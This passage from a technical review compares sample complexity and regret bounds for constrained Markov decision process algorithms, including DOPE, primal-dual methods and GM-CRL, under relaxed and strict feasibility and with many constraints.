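Online-CRL may violate the constraints while it learns. At first its confidence intervals are so wide that the program can treat a dangerous action as harmless. Theorem 2 bounds the number of bad episodes, but the bound is 6.6 × 10¹⁸ in the example, and a single bad episode can have an expected cost of up to H.

DOPE, the later algorithm by Bura and colleagues, avoids this with a penalty on uncertain costs and a known safe baseline policy. The learner must also know the baseline's expected cost, which is below the limit by a margin Δ. DOPE first runs only the baseline, for on the order of S²AH⁴/Δ² episodes. This phase explores only where the baseline goes, which is enough because the baseline satisfies the penalised constraint once the penalties along its path add up to less than Δ. The planning problem then has a solution.

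From then on, DOPE runs the solution to that problem. The penalty is large enough to cover any gap between a policy's cost in the optimistic model and its true cost. With probability at least 1 − 5δ, every policy DOPE runs has an expected cost within the limit, although a single run can exceed it.

Avoiding violations makes learning slower. DOPE's regret bound is of order (SH³/Δ)√(AK), which is H/Δ times the bound for OptCMDP. One of Bura and colleagues' tests simulates a wireless link that fills a media buffer, with a limit on its use of a fast service. The episodes have 10 steps, the limit is 5 and the baseline's cost is 1, so Δ is 4 and DOPE's regret bound is 2.5 times OptCMDP's. The formula for the baseline phase gives about 550,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the simulations, DOPE never violated the constraint, while OptCMDP learned faster but violated it significantly.

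DOPE does not apply to the grid with the bad square, because it needs a baseline policy whose cost is strictly below the limit. The limit there is 0 and costs are never negative, so no such baseline exists.

### Removing the extra factor of S

For a single constraint, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed the extra factor of S from the online sample complexity bound. Their algorithm needs about SAH³/ε² episodes under relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) under strict feasibility, where ζ is the Slater constant.

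In the analysis of Online-CRL, the factor arises because the policy's value function depends on the same data as the estimated probabilities. Liu and colleagues replace the ELP with a primal-dual method, which combines reward and cost through a weight λ and so can plan by backward induction. Because the transition probabilities may change with the step, the learner keeps separate data for each step. With backward induction, the value function from step h + 1 onwards then depends only on data from those steps. For a fixed λ and fixed visit counts for each pair, it is independent of the estimates at step h, so the errors for different next states can partly cancel.

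The algorithm adjusts λ after each solution and rounds it to a finite grid, so that a union bound can cover every possible value. It updates the estimated probabilities only when the number of visits to some pair has doubled, which limits the number of visit records needed in the proof. It then mixes the policies found for successive values of λ, since a policy for one fixed λ may break the limit.

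This result has H³ where Theorem 2 has H² because it allows transition probabilities to change with the step, and H³ is the best possible power in that setting. Fixed probabilities are a special case, so the algorithm of Liu and colleagues also solves the problem in Theorem 2. Ignoring logarithms and lower-order terms, its bound is smaller than Theorem 2's whenever H is less than S. With 25 states and 10 steps, it is 2.5 times smaller.

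Strict feasibility multiplies the number of episodes by H²/ζ², which is 100 when H = 10 and ζ = 1. In the grid with the bad square, ζ is 0, so the bound is infinite. Even under strict feasibility, the algorithm may break the limit during learning. Liu and colleagues leave problems with several constraints to future work.

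## How much harder is learning with constraints than without them?

For the simulator algorithm, the abstract's claim that constraints add only a factor logarithmic in N leaves out a factor of S.

The sharpest results with a simulator are for discounted problems. In these, a run has no last step, and a reward received after t steps is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The total reward is at most 1/(1 − γ), so this bound plays the role of the horizon H. For example, γ = 0.9 corresponds to H = 10.

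Without constraints, the optimal number of simulator calls is of order SA/((1 − γ)³ε²), up to logarithms. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2013), in *Minimax PAC Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, proved that no algorithm can do better and that theirs matches this bound when ε is small. Theorem 1 has S² instead of S. In their introduction, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues attribute the increase to both N and the size of the state space, but in the abstract they mention only N. On the 5×5 grid, the extra factor of S is 25, whereas going from one constraint to a thousand multiplies the number of calls by only 1.43.

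The claim holds in a narrower sense. Corollary 1 applies Theorem 1 to the case without constraints (N = 0), and adding constraints increases that bound only logarithmically. But the bound for N = 0 is already S times larger than an unconstrained problem requires.

The online comparison has a similar weakness. Online-CRL matches UCFH apart from log(N + 1), but UCFH was no longer the best unconstrained algorithm. According to *Accommodating Picky Customers* (Wu, Braverman and Yang, 2020), the 2017 algorithm UCBVI already attained the optimal regret, which for a single objective is of order √(H²SAK) over K episodes. UCBVI's average shortfall per episode falls below ε after about SAH²/ε² episodes, without a second factor of S.

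HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues also had no lower bound for CMDPs to compare their results with. An unconstrained problem is a CMDP whose limits are too loose to matter, so constraints cannot make the worst case easier. The bounds known in 2021 were consistent with constraints requiring anywhere from no extra samples to S·log N times as many.

### The companion paper

Later work on this question often refers to a different paper by three of the four authors, *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (HasanzadeZonuzy, Kalathil and Shakkottai, 2021), which extends the approach to discounted problems. Its simulator algorithm, GM-CRL, follows the same steps as Optimistic-GMBL, and its proof also covers all policies at once. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*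 (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) lists GM-CRL's bound as γ²S²A·log(N/δ)/((1 − γ)³ε²).

Vaswani et al. and Buckley et al. cite only the companion paper, so their comparisons with "HasanzadeZonuzy et al." refer to GM-CRL. Their conclusions apply equally to Theorem 1, because the two bounds have the same form once H replaces 1/(1 − γ).

### Is the extra factor of S necessary?

Suppose that an action leads to 100 next states, each with probability 0.01, and that the learner samples it 10,000 times. In each next state, a policy collects a reward of either 1 or 0. If a policy chosen before sampling collects the reward in 50 of these states, its expected reward is 0.5, and the estimate is typically off by 0.005 because the errors for different states partly cancel. Now suppose someone chooses the policy after seeing the data, so that it collects the reward only in the states whose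 estimated probabilities are too high. All the errors then have the same sign, and the estimate is off by about 0.04. Reducing this error to 0.005 would take 64 times as many samples, and this ratio grows in proportion to the number of next states.

Yin and Wang (2021), in *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the extra samples are unavoidable for a guarantee that covers every policy. They study offline learning, in which the learner receives a fixed set of episodes. If the data cover all state-action pairs evenly, any method that estimates a model and uses it to value every deterministic policy to within ε needs at least on the order of S²AH²/ε² episodes. For policies that are nearly optimal in the estimated model, about SAH²/ε² episodes are enough. Counted in transitions, the larger number is of the same order as the bound in Theorem 1, so a proof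 that covers every policy could not improve much on that bound.

Vaswani and colleagues showed that a learner with one constraint doesn't need such a guarantee. Their algorithm, like the online algorithm of Liu and colleagues, is a primal-dual method. In each round it solves an unconstrained problem in the estimated model using the current penalty weight λ, then adjusts λ. At the end it returns a mixture of the policies it found. It uses a slightly loosened cost limit and adds a small random amount to each reward.

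Every policy in the mixture is optimal for an unconstrained problem, so the Bellman equation applies to it, and the proof can use a technique that Yin and Wang trace to a 2020 paper by Agarwal, Kakade and Yang. To analyse the errors at one state, the proof replaces that state with one where the run stays forever and receives a fixed value. The values of the other states then no longer depend on the samples taken at that state, and the errors cancel as they do for a policy chosen before sampling. The random amounts added to the rewards ensure that one action in each state is better than the rest by a clear gap, so the replacement doesn't change the optimal policy. The union bound over the grid of weights has little effect on the bound, since even a billion possible values of λ add only 21 to the logarithm.

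The total is of order SA/((1 − γ)³ε²), the same as without constraints. Together with Yin and Wang's result, this suggests that the extra factor of S in Theorem 1 comes from requiring accuracy for every policy, not from the constraint. This is an inference, since Vaswani and colleagues do not cite Yin and Wang, but they similarly explain that a bound of order S²A corresponds to estimating every transition probability accurately.

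The newer algorithm needs more computation. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the formula for its number of rounds implies that it solves about 2.6 × 10¹¹ unconstrained problems, whereas Optimistic-GMBL solves one linear program. The constants in its bound are also larger. For 25 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, the proof's constants give roughly 3 × 10¹² simulator calls, compared with 8.6 × 10¹¹ under Theorem 1 for H = 10. On these figures, the newer bound is smaller only above about 90 states.

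Vaswani and colleagues leave open whether the same number of samples would suffice if an arbitrary CMDP solver, such as a linear program, were used on the estimated model. They mention only a bound of order S²A for that case. The example with 100 next states shows the difficulty. Suppose that collecting the reward also incurs a cost of 1 and that the limit is 0.5. Every policy with an estimated cost of exactly 0.5 is optimal in the estimated model. A solver could therefore return a policy that collects the reward mainly in states whose probabilities were underestimated, and its true cost would be about 0.54.

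### The price of strict feasibility

Constraints make learning harder if the returned policy must not exceed the cost limit at all. Suppose that γ = 0.9, so the largest possible total reward is 10, and that the cost limit is 0.30. Policy A has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0.29, and policy B has a reward of 10 and a cost of 0.30. B is the best choice, and the Slater constant ζ is 0.01.

Now suppose the learner can estimate B's cost only to within 0.001. The cost might be 0.301, so to be safe the learner has to use A in about one run out of 11. This lowers the expected reward by 0.9, which is about 900 times the error in the cost estimate.

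The general argument also uses a mixture. Take a policy that stays below the limit by ζ, use it in a fraction ε′/ζ of runs, and use the optimal policy π⋆ in the rest. The expected cost of this mixture is at least ε′ below the limit. Since each run with the safer policy gives up at most 1/(1 − γ) in reward, the total loss is at most ε′/((1 − γ)ζ). To keep the loss below ε, the learner must therefore estimate costs to within about ε′ = ε(1 − γ)ζ. Putting ε′ in place of ε in the relaxed bound gives

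SA/((1 − γ)³ε′²) = SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²).

Vaswani and colleagues obtain this upper bound with the same algorithm by tightening the limit instead of loosening it. The algorithm needs a value for ζ, but they show how to estimate it to within a factor of 2 with about SA/((1 − γ)³ζ²) further calls.

They also prove a matching lower bound, using SA + 1 CMDPs with identical rewards and costs. One is a reference, and each of the others differs from it in a single state-action pair, where the action is slightly more or less likely to keep the system in the same state. An algorithm that meets the strict guarantee on all of them has to tell them apart, which takes many samples of every pair. Liu and colleagues point out that the bound also applies to online learning, because a simulator can imitate an online learner's episodes.

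Strict feasibility thus multiplies the number of samples by 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²). In the example with policies A and B, this factor is a million. If ζ has its largest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), the factor is 1 and strict feasibility requires no extra samples. A constraint therefore makes learning much harder only when the margin ζ is narrow.

The 2021 paper does not treat strict feasibility, but the mixture argument extends its algorithm to it. A user who knows ζ can lower every limit by ε′ and run Optimistic-GMBL with tolerance ε′. The returned policy then meets the original limits, and setting ε′ to about εζ/(2H) keeps the loss in reward close to ε. The number of samples required is then of order S²AH⁵·log N/(ε²ζ²).

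### Many constraints

Vaswani and colleagues prove their bounds for one constraint, while the 2021 paper is about systems with many. Buckley and colleagues extend the primal-dual algorithm to N constraints, each with its own penalty weight. A grid with G values for each weight has Gᴺ combinations. The union bound has to cover all of them, so the number of samples under relaxed feasibility grows with log(Gᴺ) = N·log G, which is proportional to N.

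Under strict feasibility, the bound of Buckley and colleagues grows like N³. The additional N² appears to come from the step that bounds the reward lost by tightening all the limits, where they multiply the largest penalty weight by N. The mixture argument avoids this factor. They define ζ as the largest margin by which a single policy satisfies all the constraints together, so mixing in that policy creates slack under every limit at once, and the loss is still at most ε′/((1 − γ)ζ) for any N. This reasoning would reduce N³ to N. Buckley and colleagues also suspect that N³ is too large, because an earlier algorithm by Bai and colleagues has a bound linear in N, although with a sixth power of 1/(1 − γ) instead of a fifth.

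The table gives the simulator bounds as multiples of the unconstrained optimum, SA/((1 − γ)³ε²), without other logarithms.

| Result | Constraints | Relaxed feasibility | Strict feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaswani and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²) |
| Buckley and colleagues | N | N | N³/((1 − γ)²ζ²) |
| GM-CRL | N | S·log N | none given |

Under relaxed feasibility, the older bound is smaller when N exceeds S, up to logarithms. Buckley and colleagues expect N to be far below S in most applications, because people usually design constraints by hand. The networks that motivated the 2021 paper can have many more constraints, but their state spaces grow even faster. A network of 20 links, each either busy or idle, has about a million states and only 20 capacity limits, so the factor of S would matter far more there than a factor of N.

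Ideally, the bound would be of order SA·log N, without either extra factor. Buckley and colleagues leave a logarithmic dependence on N to future work, and no later result appears to have achieved it or ruled it out for discounted or fixed-horizon problems.

Results on learning with several objectives show why a bound of SA·log N is hard to reach by covering all the weights. Yin and Wang show for offline data that a factor of log K is enough if a learner has K reward functions and needs a good policy for each one separately. A primal-dual method also needs good policies for infinitely many weighted combinations of the costs. Wu and colleagues study a learner that explores first and must then serve any weighting of d objectives, like a self-driving car whose passengers prefer different driving styles. They prove that it needs at least on the order of min{d, S}·SAH²/ε² episodes. This suggests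 that a proof of SA·log N cannot require good policies for every possible weighting, though their result is not a lower bound for a CMDP, which has only one set of limits to satisfy.

Miryoosefi and Jin (2021), in *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use this kind of exploration to solve online CMDPs. Their learner first gathers data without using rewards or costs, then adjusts the weights and solves an unconstrained problem for each setting. The bound is min{N, S}·SAH⁴/ε² episodes, assuming that the N costs of an action form a vector of length at most 1. This seems to combine the advantages of both approaches, but HasanzadeZonuzy et al. allow each cost to be as large as 1, so the length can reach √N. Rescaling the costs to fit the assumption also shrinks the tolerance by a factor of √N, which multiplies the bound by N.

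A more promising result appeared in August 2020, the same month as the first preprint of the 2021 paper. Jin and Sidford (2020), in *Efficiently Solving MDPs with Stochastic Mirror Descent*, consider the average reward per step over an endless run. They assume that under every policy the system settles into its long-run behaviour within a mixing time t_mix, whatever its starting state. With a simulator, their algorithm needs on the order of

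(t_mix²·SA + N)·(D²/ε²)·log(N·SA)

samples, where D measures the size of the constraints. Here N appears only inside the logarithm and in a separate term, which stays small until N is comparable to t_mix²·SA. Instead of estimating a model and covering a grid, the algorithm updates its policy and its values a little after each sample.

This result may carry over to discounted problems. A discounted problem is equivalent to an average-reward problem in which the system returns to s₀ with probability 1 − γ after every step. The mixing time is then of order 1/(1 − γ), and an error of ε in the discounted total becomes an error of (1 − γ)ε in the average. Substituting both gives a main term of order SA·log(N·SA)/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) for constraints of a fixed size. This is an inference from the bound that Jin and Sidford state, not a published theorem. If it holds in detail, SA·log N scaling is already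 achievable under relaxed feasibility, with one extra factor of 1/(1 − γ).

### Average reward and large state spaces

For average-reward problems without such a strong mixing assumption, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives a lower bound of order SA(B + h)/(ε²ζ²) under strict feasibility, and an algorithm that matches it up to logarithmic factors. The horizon is replaced by B, which relates to states that the system eventually leaves for good, and h, which relates to differences in long-run value between starting states. The factor 1/ζ² remains, so a narrower margin ζ still requires more samples.

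All these bounds grow with S, so they are impractical for systems with very many states. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) assumes that a limited number of features describes each state-action pair, and it samples only a selected set of pairs. Miryoosefi and Jin make a similar assumption for online learning and prove a bound of order d³H⁶/ε² episodes, where d is the number of features. This bound does not depend on the number of states, but it is useful only if the features describe the system's transitions accurately.
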